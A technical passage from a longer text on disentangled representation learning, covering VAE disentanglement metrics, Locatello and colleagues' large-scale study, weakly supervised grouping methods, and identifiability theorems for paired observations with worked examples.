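However, the coordinate that varies least can still vary a lot. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) constructed a representation of three independent Gaussian factors whose first coordinate is 0.5z_1 + 0.4z_2 + 0.5z_3 and whose other two are similar mixtures. Fixing z_1 leaves about 62% of the first coordinate's variance and 76% of the variance of each of the others, so the metric picks the first coordinate every time. The same happens for the other factors, so the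 representation gets a perfect FactorVAE score although every coordinate mixes all three factors.

The remaining scores do not require anyone to fix a factor. They start from a table that relates every coordinate to every factor, and then summarise the table in one number. For the mutual information gap, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, used the mutual information I(c_j; z_i) between coordinate j and factor i:

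MIG = (1/d) Σ_i [ I(c_{j(i)}; z_i) − max_{j ≠ j(i)} I(c_j; z_i) ] / H(z_i)

Here j(i) is the coordinate with the most information about factor i, and H(z_i) is the factor's entropy, the total uncertainty about it. The gap is small when two coordinates share the information about a factor, so the score penalizes rotated representations. It also penalizes storing hue as a sine and a cosine, which the group version of the definition allows. But a coordinate can hold several factors without lowering the score. For example, if size and hue each take only the values 0 and 1, a single coordinate equal to 2 × size + hue determines both. If the only other coordinate is constant, the MIG is 1, the maximum.

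The Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score comes from Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan's *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017). It replaces mutual information with how well a simple model predicts the factor from one coordinate. For continuous factors the model is a linear regression, so the score can be too low for a disentangled representation and too high for an entangled one. Sepliarskaia and colleagues obtained only 0.32 for the disentangled representation (z_1¹⁵, z_2¹⁵), but 0.98 for (z_1, z_1²⁵ + z_2²⁵, z_2), whose middle coordinate mixes the factors nonlinearly. Kumar and colleagues noted that a low score does not rule out good disentanglement when several coordinates share a factor. They suggested grouping correlated coordinates before computing the score, which would bring it closer to the group version of the definition.

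Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score is instead computed for each coordinate and then averaged. For each coordinate, it takes the squared mutual information with every factor except the best-matching one, adds these up, and divides the sum by (d − 1) times the squared mutual information with the best match. The coordinate's score is 1 minus this ratio. The measure is lenient, since a coordinate with 1 bit about size, 0.5 bits about hue and none about position gets 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. A representation in which every coordinate copies the size would score 1, so Ridgeway and Mozer proposed reporting explicitness alongside modularity.

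### The DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They train one model per factor to predict its value from the whole representation, using a method such as a random forest that also reports how much each input contributed. Let R_ji be the importance of coordinate j for predicting factor i, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. With d factors and m coordinates, the first two scores are:

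- Disentanglement of coordinate j: D_j = 1 + Σ_i P_ji log_d P_ji, where P_ji = R_ji / Σ_k R_jk.
- Completeness for factor i: C_i = 1 + Σ_j R_ji log_m R_ji.

The sums are negative entropies. D_j is 1 if coordinate j matters for only one factor, and 0 if it matters equally for all factors. C_i is 1 if only one coordinate matters for factor i, and 0 if all coordinates matter equally. Overall completeness is the unweighted average of the C_i. Overall disentanglement weights each D_j by coordinate j's share of the total importance, so unused coordinates hardly count. This is a sensible way to handle unused coordinates, which cause trouble for a strict reading of the definition.

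Here is an importance matrix for three coordinates and two factors:

| | size | hue |
|---|---|---|
| first coordinate | 0.9 | 0 |
| second coordinate | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| third coordinate | 0 | 0.5 |

The first and third coordinates each matter for only one factor, so D_1 = D_3 = 1. The second coordinate's shares are 1/6 and 5/6, so D_2 = 0.35. The weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so overall disentanglement is about 0.80. Completeness is 0.70 for size and 0.37 for hue, an average of 0.54. If the first coordinate alone predicted size, disentanglement would rise to 1 but completeness only to 0.68, because hue would still occupy two coordinates. Under the group version of the 2020 definition, that representation could be perfectly disentangled. If instead one coordinate did all the predicting for both factors, completeness would be 1 and disentanglement 0.

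The entropy formula penalizes a coordinate heavily for putting even small amounts of importance on other factors. In an example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, each of eleven coordinates puts 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the other ten. The disentanglement score is only 0.6, although every coordinate clearly has one main factor.

The third score, informativeness, measures how accurately the trained models predict the factors, so it covers the requirement that the representation lose no information. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) proved that if prediction is perfect and disentanglement and completeness are both 1, the representation equals the true factors up to order and a coordinate-wise reparameterisation, which is the single-coordinate version of the definition. The proof assumes that there are as many coordinates as factors, that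 the prediction function is invertible and differentiable, and that the function ignores any coordinate with an importance of zero. By contrast, a linear mixture that spreads every factor evenly over all coordinates has perfect informativeness but a disentanglement score of 0.

### The study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested six methods that modify the VAE objective to encourage disentanglement: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. AnnealedVAE gradually raises the permitted KL, as Burgess and colleagues had done. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize the total correlation, which is the KL divergence between the aggregate posterior and the product of its marginal distributions. It is zero only when the learned coordinates are independent. The two DIP-VAEs push the covariance between coordinates towards zero.

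Kim and Mnih preferred this penalty to a higher β, which also removes information about the image. They warned that a low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement, because a representation that does not depend on the image has a total correlation of zero. The completely entangled factors f(z) in the theorem also have a total correlation of zero, even though they keep all the information.

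For each method, the study used six regularisation strengths (the weight on the method's penalty) and 50 random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights, among other things. Across seven data sets, this produced 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten coordinates. Four of the data sets were versions of dSprites, some with added colour, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream* as background. The others showed cars, toys and simple three-dimensional scenes. The researchers computed six scores for every model, leaving out DCI completeness. The 2020 journal version added photographs of a robot arm and a seventh score.

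The penalties mostly had their intended effect, as coordinates sampled from the encoder's distributions were nearly uncorrelated. However, the means of those distributions, which serve as the representation, were often much more correlated, and for β-VAE and β-TCVAE this correlation grew as the penalty increased. One plausible reason is that coordinates with little information have means close to zero, and the encoder's noise hides any correlation between them in the samples.

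No objective was consistently best, and the choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The objective's share varied widely between datasets. For the BetaVAE score, it was 89% on the *Scream* images but 1% on the cars.

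To test whether disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed for learning, the researchers trained classifiers to predict the factors from each representation. They divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000, and this ratio did not reliably rise with the disentanglement scores. Accuracy rose with the scores on the dSprites data sets, though this may be because some scores partly measure how much information a representation contains. The evidence against a benefit from disentanglement is weaker than it looks, because few of the models were well disentangled and predicting the factors does not especially require a representation that separates them. In the journal version, Locatello and colleagues cite van Steenkiste and co-authors, who found that disentanglement did reduce the number of examples needed for abstract visual reasoning.

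All these results come from a narrow range of conditions. The images were mostly synthetic, the factors were independent, discrete and uniformly distributed, and the researchers varied only one setting per method.

### Disagreement between the scores

In 2019 all the scores except Modularity appeared to be correlated, strongly on most versions of dSprites and mildly elsewhere. In the journal version, Locatello and colleagues looked more closely and found that the scores measure different things. They compared two models of three-dimensional scenes that appear about equally disentangled when one varies their coordinates and looks at the decoded images. The first model had the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second had the higher DCI disentanglement score (0.94 against 0.77).

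To find the cause, the researchers separated the two stages of the table-based scores and applied every summary formula to the same table. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness then always agreed closely, while DCI disentanglement agreed with them less. This is expected from the formulas, since the first three penalize a factor for occupying several coordinates, not a coordinate for holding several factors. Switching between mutual information, decision trees and linear classifiers to estimate the table also changed the ranking of the models. The researchers recommended the DCI formula, ideally applied to both a mutual information table and a decision-tree table.

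A result reported with a single score is therefore hard to interpret. Among these scores, DCI disentanglement together with informativeness seems to match the 2020 definition best, because that definition allows a group of coordinates per factor, whereas a high MIG requires a single one.

### Choosing a model without labels

Since the seed matters so much, anyone training these models needs a way to pick out the good runs. Locatello and colleagues first tried quantities that require no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation. None correlated consistently with the disentanglement scores across data sets.

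Locatello et al. then tried carrying settings over from a data set with known factors. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked a seed, a score and a data set at random, and found the method and regularisation strength that did best there. They then trained a model with that setting from a different seed and compared it to a model chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model with the chosen setting did at least as well as the random one.

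| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%. A good setting helps with new seeds on the same data, but most of the advantage disappears on new data, which is where a practitioner would need it. The journal version repeated this with its larger set of models and got 81.9% in the best case and 52.7% in the worst. Even with a well-chosen setting, a practitioner still can't tell which of its 50 runs succeeded.

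Researchers could use the disentanglement scores to identify the good runs, but computing the scores requires many labelled images or control of the generator. Locatello and colleagues objected to selecting runs this way because a method selected with labels is no longer unsupervised and should be compared with methods that also train on labels. They thought it was worth exploring a heuristic based on the stability of results, which Duan and co-authors had proposed in 2019. Their own 2020 work with image pairs provided another way to select models without labels.

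## Supervision with labels and known groups, 2018 to 2020

Researchers often use 10,000 labelled images to compute a disentanglement score, but far fewer are enough to identify the training runs that produced well-disentangled models. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained more than 52,000 models on four data sets and used the factor values of only 100 or 1,000 images. A hundred labels cover 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of the car images. The impossibility theorem does not apply in this setting, because it concerns learners that never observe a factor value.

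They used the labels in two ways. In the first, they trained four kinds of VAE without labels, in cohorts of 36 models, and used the labels only to choose the best model in each cohort. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores can't be used for this, since they require someone to fix a factor and generate new images, so they tried MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP. On dSprites, MIG and DCI disentanglement computed from 100 labels ranked the models in much the same order as most of the full test scores. SAP was less reliable. It trains a classifier for each pair of coordinate and factor, and a factor can have more values than there were labels. The type of car, for example, has 183.

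In the second, they put the labels into training, by adding a penalty for each labelled image to the VAE objective:

R(x, z) = −Σ_i [ z_i log σ(r_i(x)) + (1 − z_i) log(1 − σ(r_i(x))) ]

Each factor value z_i lies between 0 and 1, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into that range. The penalty is smallest when σ(r_i(x)) = z_i, so it pushes coordinate i towards being an invertible function of factor i alone. This property is the single-coordinate version of the definition, with the order of the coordinates also fixed. An encoder trained on the labelled images alone did worse than the methods that also used the unlabelled images.

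With 100 labels, training on the labels gave better results than using them only to select models in 70.5% of trials, each with a randomly chosen score and data set. This fell to 64.8% when the researchers reduced every label to five levels, and to 67.5% when they gave each label a 10% chance of being random. When they labelled only two randomly chosen factors, the two approaches did equally well with 100 labels, and training on the labels did better in 62.6% of trials with 1,000. They therefore advise labelling many factors coarsely rather than a few precisely.

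The penalty also relies on the order of the values. When the researchers shuffled each factor's values, so that neighbouring labels no longer meant similar images, training on labels lost much of its benefit. β-VAEs trained on 100 labels then beat the β-VAEs selected by MIG in 33.9% of comparisons, down from 53.9%. Part of the gain therefore comes from assuming that a factor's values have a natural order, which is reasonable for size or position but not for a factor such as the type of car.

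### Groups with something in common

Images that have something in common, such as several photographs of the same person, are often easier to collect than to label. Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin (2017), in *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder*, designed a VAE for such groups. It splits the representation into a content part shared by all the images in a group and a style part specific to each image. If each group consists of squares with the same hue, the content part should encode hue, and the style part should encode size and position.

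The encoder computes a separate Gaussian distribution for the content of each image. The model then combines these into one distribution for the group, and the decoder rebuilds every image from the common content and that image's own style. Since the content is common to the whole group, style must encode whatever varies between the images.

In the Multi-Level VAE, combining means multiplying the Gaussian densities, which gives another Gaussian. For a content coordinate with mean μ_k and variance v_k for image k, the group's variance v and mean μ satisfy

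1/v = Σ_k 1/v_k and μ = v Σ_k μ_k / v_k.

The mean is a weighted average in which images with small variances count for more. Hosoya (2018), in *A simple probabilistic deep generative model for learning generalizable disentangled representations*, thought this more complicated than necessary. His Group VAE takes plain averages over the K images in the group:

μ = (1/K) Σ_k μ_k and v = (1/K) Σ_k v_k.

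Suppose a group has two images, and the encoder gives means 1 and 2 and variances 1 and 0.25 for one content coordinate. The Group VAE averages both, giving a mean of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and a variance of (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The Multi-Level VAE adds the inverse variances, 1 and 4, so its variance is 1/5 = 0.2. Its mean is 0.2 × (1 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.8, much closer to the second image's mean. The Multi-Level VAE's variance is smaller than either image's own because each additional image counts as further evidence about the content, whereas in the Group VAE, ten images with equal variances give the same variance as one.

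Bouchacourt and colleagues tested their model on handwritten digits, grouped by digit, and on about 800,000 photographs of celebrities, grouped by person. None of the 25,000 people in the test photographs appeared in the training data. When the researchers combined the content code of one photograph with the style code of another, the resulting image had the facial features of the first and the background colour and face direction of the second. A classifier could identify the person from the content code about as well as from the whole code of an ordinary VAE, while the style code gave no information about identity.

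Hosoya compared the two rules on classes of objects that the models had not seen in training. He kept the content code of one image per class and assigned every other test image to the class whose code was most similar to its own. If content is free of pose and viewpoint, one example per class should be enough. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over ten models of each kind, from a later version of the work, *Group-based Learning of Disentangled Representations with Generalizability for Novel Contents* (2018).

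| | Group VAE | Multi-Level VAE | VAE without groups | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 44.3 | 24.5 | 9.1 | 0.3 |
| Chairs | 58.4 | 53.3 | 18.4 | 0.6 |
| Videos of pedestrians | 27.1 | 30.1 | 14.2 | 0.4 |
| Game characters | 81.3 | 53.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Toys | 37.5 | 31.2 | 12.9 | 4.0 |

Grouping helped on every data set. The plain average did better on four of the five, though on chairs the gap was smaller than the variation between models.

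The weighting probably explains the Multi-Level VAE's weaker results on faces. Hosoya examined one such model and found that each content coordinate had a small variance for faces seen from one angle and a large variance for faces seen from other angles. A coordinate with a large variance hardly affects the weighted average, so different coordinates ended up describing the face from different angles. This model used 40 content coordinates, compared with 13 in a similar Group VAE. Such a code is reasonable in that a frontal photograph contains little information about the ears, but it makes the content code depend on viewpoint, a dependence the grouping was supposed to remove.

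Both models can also fail in the opposite direction, by putting content into the style code. Each image has its own style code, so a large enough style code could describe the whole image and leave the content code unused. Hosoya had to restrict style to two or three coordinates to prevent this. *Adversarial Disentanglement with Grouped Observations* criticises both models for having no explicit mechanism to prevent it. The earlier *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) reported a similar problem with pairs of images labelled with the attribute that had changed. Training an encoder and decoder to reconstruct the images could fail to separate the factors when the representation had too many coordinates, and in general nothing guaranteed that a model would separate all of them.

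### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu and colleagues worked out what different kinds of supervision do guarantee. They considered three kinds, each concerning a known set I of factors:

- **Restricted labelling** gives the values of the factors in I for every image, and no other values.
- **Match pairing** gives pairs of images that have the same values for the factors in I, without giving those values. The other factors vary.
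- **Rank pairing** gives two unrelated images and one bit, which records which of them has the larger value of a single factor. The factor has to be one that can be put in order, such as size.

The data for the Multi-Level VAE and the Group VAE are a form of match pairing with groups in place of pairs, but Shu and colleagues train a generator g that turns latent coordinates ẑ into images. For match pairing, they draw ẑ_I once and the remaining coordinates twice, and g produces two images that have ẑ_I in common. Training has to make the distribution of these generated pairs the same as the distribution of the real pairs. This keeps the shared factors out of the unshared style coordinates, because if those coordinates carried any of the shared factors, the two generated images would sometimes differ in a factor that real pairs always share.

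Shu and colleagues use the example of a collection of objects that vary in size, shape and colour. By their definition, the latent coordinate ẑ_1 disentangles size if it satisfies both consistency and restrictiveness. Consistency means that the size never changes as long as ẑ_1 stays fixed. Restrictiveness means that changing ẑ_1 alone changes nothing except the size.

To write this as formulas, let ∖I stand for all the indices outside I, and let e* be a perfect measuring device that takes an image and returns its true factors. For consistency, draw ẑ_I once, and then draw the other coordinates twice, independently, from their distribution given ẑ_I. The set I is consistent, written C(I), if

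E‖ e*_I(g(ẑ_I, ẑ_∖I)) − e*_I(g(ẑ_I, ẑ′_∖I)) ‖² = 0.

For restrictiveness, draw ẑ_∖I once and ẑ_I twice. The set I is restricted, written R(I), if

E‖ e*_∖I(g(ẑ_I, ẑ_∖I)) − e*_∖I(g(ẑ′_I, ẑ_∖I)) ‖² = 0.

Disentanglement of I, written D(I), means that both hold. The definitions also work for correlated factors, because the second draw is always conditional on whatever stays fixed.

These are generator-based tests: they start from latent coordinates and measure the true factors of the resulting images, so they need the perfect measuring device. The encoder-based tests go the other way. They start from true factors and look at the learned coordinates, so they concern the composite map c. Encoder-based consistency requires

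E‖ c_I(z_I, z_∖I) − c_I(z_I, z′_∖I) ‖² = 0,

which means that the coordinates in I depend only on the factors in I. A researcher can check this with pairs of images known to share the factors in I, without knowing any factor values, which the usual scores require.

In their experiments, Shu and colleagues turned the encoder-based test into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing the expected squared difference above by its value for two unrelated images and subtracting the result from 1. They scored restrictiveness in the same way. In the map c = (s, s + h) from the earlier table, suppose size s and hue h are independent and have equal variance. The first coordinate does not depend on hue, so the consistency score for size is 1. For restrictiveness, we resample the size and keep the hue. The expected squared change in the second coordinate is then twice the variance of s, compared with four times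 that variance for unrelated images, so the score is 0.5.

### What each kind of supervision guarantees

Shu and colleagues' first theorem is that, for all three kinds of supervision, if a model exactly reproduces the distribution of the supervised data, then C(I) holds in both its generator-based and encoder-based forms. The model must belong to a class in which every factor can be recovered from the image, and a few continuity conditions must hold.

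For match pairing, the proof compares the measuring device's values for the factors in I on the two images of a pair. The difference is always zero for real pairs, because they share those factors. Generated pairs have the same distribution, so the difference is zero for them too, which is the formula for C(I). For restricted labelling, the device's reading equals the label on every real image, so on every generated image it equals ẑ_I, whatever the other coordinates are. For rank pairing, if two generated images had the same ẑ_i but different true values of factor i, slightly changing their coordinates would give pairs in the wrong order. These pairs would have positive probability, which contradicts the match with the real data.

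The theorem does not cover R(I), and a variation on the size, shape and colour example shows why. Suppose all three factors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and colour is a hue that wraps round from 1 to 0. The learned generator could then draw an object with size ẑ_1, shape ẑ_2 and hue ẑ_3 + ẑ_1. Fixing ẑ_1 fixes the size, so size is consistent. But raising ẑ_1 by 0.2 makes the object larger and moves its hue a fifth of the way round the colour wheel, so ẑ_1 is not restricted to size.

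Pairs that share a size can't reveal this fault. In the real pairs, the two hues are independent of each other and of the size. In the generated pairs, both hues are shifted by the same amount, ẑ_1, but a uniform hue stays uniform after any such shift. The hues are therefore still independent of each other and of the size, so the generated pairs have exactly the right distribution. Labels for size would not help either. Shu and colleagues' own counterexample uses the same idea without the jump where hue wraps round. In it, two factors form a point in a disc, and the learned generator rotates the disc by an angle equal to the first latent coordinate.

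Grouping photographs by person therefore guarantees at most that the content code determines who is in the picture. The same style code could still mean "facing left" for one person and "facing right" for another. Grouping does not rule this out, so if a trained model's style codes mean the same thing for everyone, that is due to the network and the training method.

### Combining several kinds of pairs

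Supervision on one set of factors can make up for what is missing on another. Shu and colleagues proved a small set of rules for working out the combined effect:

| Rule | Statement |
|---|---|
| Complement | C(I) holds exactly when R(∖I) holds |
| Union | C(I) and C(J) imply C(I ∪ J); R(I) and R(J) imply R(I ∪ J) |
| Intersection | C(I) and C(J) imply C(I ∩ J); R(I) and R(J) imply R(I ∩ J) |
| Full disentanglement | If every single factor is consistent, or every single factor is restricted, then every factor is disentangled |

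The complement rule follows from the definitions, because C(I) and R(∖I) both mean that resampling the coordinates outside I leaves the factors in I unchanged.

As an example of the intersection rule, suppose the pairs in one collection share size and shape, {1, 2}, and the pairs in another share shape and colour, {2, 3}. Matching the first collection gives C({1, 2}), so shape can depend only on ẑ_1 and ẑ_2. Matching the second gives C({2, 3}), so shape can depend only on ẑ_2 and ẑ_3. Shape therefore depends on ẑ_2 alone, which is C({2}), although no pair in either collection shared only shape.

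Shape is still not fully disentangled. If shape is a number, such as how elongated the object is, a generator with size ẑ_1 + ẑ_2, shape ẑ_2 and colour ẑ_3 + ẑ_2 satisfies both C({1, 2}) and C({2, 3}), but changing ẑ_2 changes all three factors. Adding a third collection, whose pairs share size and colour, disentangles all three. Intersecting {1, 3} with each of the other two sets gives C({1}) and C({3}), so every factor is consistent, which implies that every factor is disentangled.

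The intersection argument can fail if some combinations of coordinates never occur. Suppose ẑ_1 and ẑ_3 are always both low or both high. Shape could then be ẑ_2 in the low cases and ẑ_2 + 1 in the high ones. Resampling ẑ_3 with ẑ_1 fixed never switches cases, and neither does resampling ẑ_1 with ẑ_3 fixed, so both sets of coordinates appear to determine shape even though ẑ_2 alone does not. Shu and colleagues exclude this by assuming that a path connects any two relevant combinations, with each step changing only the coordinates in one of the two sets.

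### Experiments with 864 models

Shu and colleagues tested these predictions on five data sets: Shapes3D, dSprites, dSprites with backgrounds from *The Scream*, SmallNORB and Cars3D. They trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real data. They then trained an encoder to approximately invert each generator, using only generated images, and ran the encoder-based tests on that encoder.

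The most detailed results are for Shapes3D, whose simple three-dimensional scenes have six factors, including the colours of the floor, wall and object. The researchers trained 864 models, each with supervision aimed at one factor. Some models had labels or rankings for that factor. Others had pairs of images that shared only that factor, which should make it consistent, or pairs that differed only in that factor, which should make it restricted by the complement rule. The targeted factor generally scored highest on the predicted property. To test the intersection rule, the researchers trained further models on two kinds of pairs together, and five of six cases matched the prediction. In the sixth, the GAN had failed to match the data under one setting of the second network.

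However, these models also scored well on properties they hadn't been trained for. Across the 864 models, consistency and restrictiveness for the same factor were strongly correlated, even though neither implies the other. Supervision can't explain this, so Shu and colleagues attribute it to the models' inductive biases. They suspect that the correlation also misled earlier researchers, who saw that labels or shared values for a factor seemed to disentangle it and concluded that such supervision was sufficient. The correlation isn't perfect. Shu and colleagues found exceptions among the models from Locatello and colleagues' large unsupervised study. In one model, a coordinate determined the object's colour but also changed other things. In another, a coordinate changed only the object's colour but did not determine it. They left open why the two properties usually go together.

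When the researchers supplied pairs or rankings for every factor, the models had consistently high MIG scores on all five data sets, well above those of a GAN without supervision. On some measures they scored higher than a GAN trained with all the factor values. Average consistency and restrictiveness correlated with the usual scores, so researchers can also use pairs to choose between training runs.

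### Who knows what a group shares?

Collecting pairs can be much easier than labelling. For example, Shu and colleagues note that it is easier to find pictures of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. Bouchacourt and colleagues point out that their algorithm does not require information about which factor a grouping is based on. But whoever forms the groups must still make sure that the images in each one share a factor. For full disentanglement, Shu and colleagues' method also requires a separate collection of pairs or rankings for every factor, each marked with the factor it concerns, which means six collections for Shapes3D.

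This is easy when a program draws the images but hard when a camera records them. For example, the objects and lighting in the robot-arm video may change between frames, as well as the joint angles. Locatello and colleagues noted in their 2020 paper that knowing exactly what such images share may require human labelling or tightly controlled recording. They also found that the group methods do worse when this knowledge is incomplete, and they used pairs of images whose shared factors are unknown instead.

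## Pairs with unknown changes and the identifiability theorem, 2020

The generative model that Locatello and colleagues proposed in 2020 for pairs with unknown shared factors produces each pair in four steps:

1. Draw values z = (z_1, …, z_d) for all the factors, each independently of the others.
2. Draw the shared set S at random from the sets of d − k factors.
3. Draw new values z̃ for the k factors outside S.
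4. Render both images. The first is x_1 = g*(z) and the second is x_2 = g*(f(z, z̃, S)), where f keeps the entries of z whose indices are in S and replaces the others with z̃.

The learner sees x_1 and x_2, but not z, z̃ or S.

Suppose a camera films a robot arm, and four factors determine each frame: the angles of two joints, the colour of the object in the gripper and the colour of the background, each scaled from 0 to 1. Let k = 2. The model might draw z = (0.20, 0.65, 0.30, 0.80) and S = {2, 3}, which keeps the second joint and the object's colour. If the new values for the other two factors are 0.35 and 0.10, the second image has the factors (0.35, 0.65, 0.30, 0.10). The paper illustrates the model with a similar pair, two images of a robot that differ only in one joint and the background colour.

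In real video, a moving joint turns slightly between two frames taken a moment apart, whereas in the model, its new value is unrelated to the old one.

### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

The paper's main theoretical result, Theorem 1, assumes the following:

- The factors are independent and all have the same continuous distribution, which is also the distribution of the new values z̃.
- The generator g* is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth.
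- If S and S′ are two independent draws of the shared set, then P(S ∩ S′ = {i}) > 0 for every factor i. In other words, each factor is sometimes the only one that two shared sets have in common.
- The learner has unlimited pairs and knows k, which is the same for every pair.

A candidate model consists of a distribution over latent coordinates, a generator and a distribution over shared sets. By the theorem, every candidate that satisfies the same assumptions and exactly reproduces the distribution of the pairs is disentangled, meaning that its aggregate posterior is a coordinate-wise reparameterisation of the true distribution of the factors, up to the order of the coordinates. With single images, by contrast, there are entangled models that fit the data perfectly, by the impossibility theorem.

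Locatello and colleagues call their assumptions strictly weaker than those of Shu and colleagues, because nobody has to record which factors a pair shares. The remaining assumptions are still strong. An invertible generator means that the value of every factor can be determined from any image, which is false if the arm hides the object. Continuity excludes factors such as object type, yet the data sets in the paper's experiments have discrete factors. Requiring all factors to have the same distribution is a minor restriction, since a change of scale can give any continuous factor a uniform distribution.

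Locatello and colleagues explain that the condition on shared sets, the least familiar assumption, ensures that the pairs contain some information about each factor. A factor that never changes within a pair, such as the room in which someone recorded the video, belongs to every shared set and so to every intersection. The condition then fails for all the other factors. It also fails for a factor that always changes, such as camera sensor noise, which the model treats as a factor. This noise is different in every frame and so never belongs to S.

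### The proof in four steps

The proof compares a candidate generator g with the true generator g*. The candidate's encoder is g⁻¹, and applying it to the output of g* gives the map c(z) = g⁻¹(g*(z)), which the paper writes as h⁻¹. The aim is to show that each coordinate of c depends on a single factor.

The first step considers one fixed shared set S. Under the candidate model, the two images of a pair have d − k latent coordinates in common. There must therefore be a set T of d − k coordinates such that, with probability 1,

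c_i(z) = c_i(f(z, z̃, S)) for every i in T,

c_j(z) ≠ c_j(f(z, z̃, S)) for every j outside T.

These are equations (7) and (8) of the paper, rewritten for the composite map. The coordinates in T stay the same between the two images, and all the others change.

The proof uses the known k here because it fixes the size of T. For example, suppose each pair differs in one factor and the learner considers the entangled map (size + hue, size − hue, position). When only the hue changes, two coordinates change and one stays the same. A learner who knows that k = 1 can reject this map because T must have two members, whereas knowing only that something stays the same would not rule it out.

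In the second step, Locatello and colleagues write every candidate generator as g = g* ∘ h, where h is a smooth invertible map that turns the candidate's latent coordinates into true factor values. This is always possible because g* and g are both smooth and invertible. They then no longer need to consider the images and only have to find which maps c = h⁻¹ satisfy the two equations.

The third step, still for a fixed S, shows that c separates the shared factors from the changed ones. The coordinates in T depend only on the factors in S, and the other coordinates depend only on the other factors. This is block recovery, with one block for S and one for the other factors.

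The fourth step lets S vary. Each shared set needs its own T. If two different shared sets had the same T, its d − k coordinates could depend only on the factors that both sets contain. There are fewer than d − k of those, too few for an invertible map. This is the second place where the proof uses k. Locatello and colleagues also argue that intersections correspond: if two shared sets have exactly one factor in common, then the matching sets of coordinates have exactly one coordinate in common, and that coordinate depends on that factor alone. By assumption this happens for every factor, which gives equation (14),

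c_i(z) = φ_i(z_π(i)) for every i,

where π is a reordering of the factors and each φ_i is an invertible function of one variable.

With unlimited data, the learner could infer k from the distribution of pairs, because the possible second images for a given first image form surfaces of dimension k. The paper notes that d can be inferred from the distribution in the same way. With finite data, the learner has to estimate or assume k.

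### Three factors with one change

The coloured squares have three factors: size (1), hue (2) and position (3). If each pair differs in exactly one factor, the possible shared sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Suppose all three sets are equally likely and a candidate model fits the pairs. The table shows one way its coordinates could match the factors.

| Shared factors | Changed factor | Coordinates that stay the same | Consequence |
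|---|---|---|---|
| size, hue | position | first, third | neither depends on position |
| size, position | hue | second, third | neither depends on hue |
| hue, position | size | first, second | neither depends on size |

The third coordinate depends on neither position nor hue, so it depends only on size. By the same reasoning, the first coordinate depends only on hue and the second only on position. The candidate is disentangled, although the learner never found out which factor had changed in any pair.

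The condition on shared sets holds in this example. The sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} have only size in common, {1, 2} and {2, 3} have only hue, and {1, 3} and {2, 3} have only position. Two independent draws produce each of these intersections with probability 2/9 and give the same set twice with probability 1/3. The reasoning is the same as in Shu and colleagues' intersection rule, except that here the learner is not told which collection a pair comes from.

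### Four factors with one change

With the square's brightness as a fourth factor and k still equal to 1, each shared set has three members, and any two different sets have two members in common. For example, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} both contain size and hue. No two draws have exactly one factor in common, so the assumption fails for every factor and Theorem 1 does not apply.

Counting shows how general this problem is, though the resulting bound is not part of the theorem's statement. Any two sets of d − k factors, chosen from d factors, have at least 2(d − k) − d = d − 2k members in common. This number is 1 or less only if k ≥ (d − 1)/2, so five factors need at least two changes per pair, and the six factors of Shapes3D need at least three. If all shared sets of the right size are possible, k ≥ (d − 1)/2 is also enough for the condition to hold.

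The paper's setting is motivated by pairs that differ in only a few factors, but when the total number of factors is large, the theorem covers only pairs in which about half or more of them change.

The condition is stronger than necessary, and equation (7) alone is enough for the case k = 1. In pairs where only factor i changes, only one coordinate can change, because T has d − 1 members. The other coordinates keep their values whatever new value the factor takes, so they do not depend on it. Column i of the Jacobian therefore has at most one nonzero entry.

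If every factor is sometimes the only one that changes, every column of the Jacobian has exactly one nonzero entry. Two columns cannot have their nonzero entries in the same row, because some other row would then contain only zeros and the Jacobian would not be invertible. So each factor affects exactly one coordinate, and no two factors affect the same one. The case of one change is therefore identifiable after all with four factors, and with any larger number.

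### A counterexample to step 3

The proof also has a gap in step 3. Its conclusion for a fixed shared set is too strong, and a counterexample needs only three factors. Suppose the factors are independent standard Gaussians, and every pair shares only the first one, so that S = {1} and k = 2. Consider the composite map

c(z) = (z_1, R(z_1)(z_2, z_3)),

where R(z_1) rotates the plane by an angle of z_1 radians. This map is smooth, and its smooth inverse rotates the plane back.

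Equation (7) holds with T = {1}, because the first coordinate is z_1, which both images share. Equation (8) also holds, because the two images have different, unrelated values of (z_2, z_3), and each of these two coordinates still differs with probability 1 after both points rotate by the same angle.

The map even reproduces the distribution of the pairs. For any value of z_1, rotating two independent standard Gaussians gives two independent standard Gaussians, and this holds for both images in a pair. Therefore, a learner with unlimited pairs of this kind could not reject the map.

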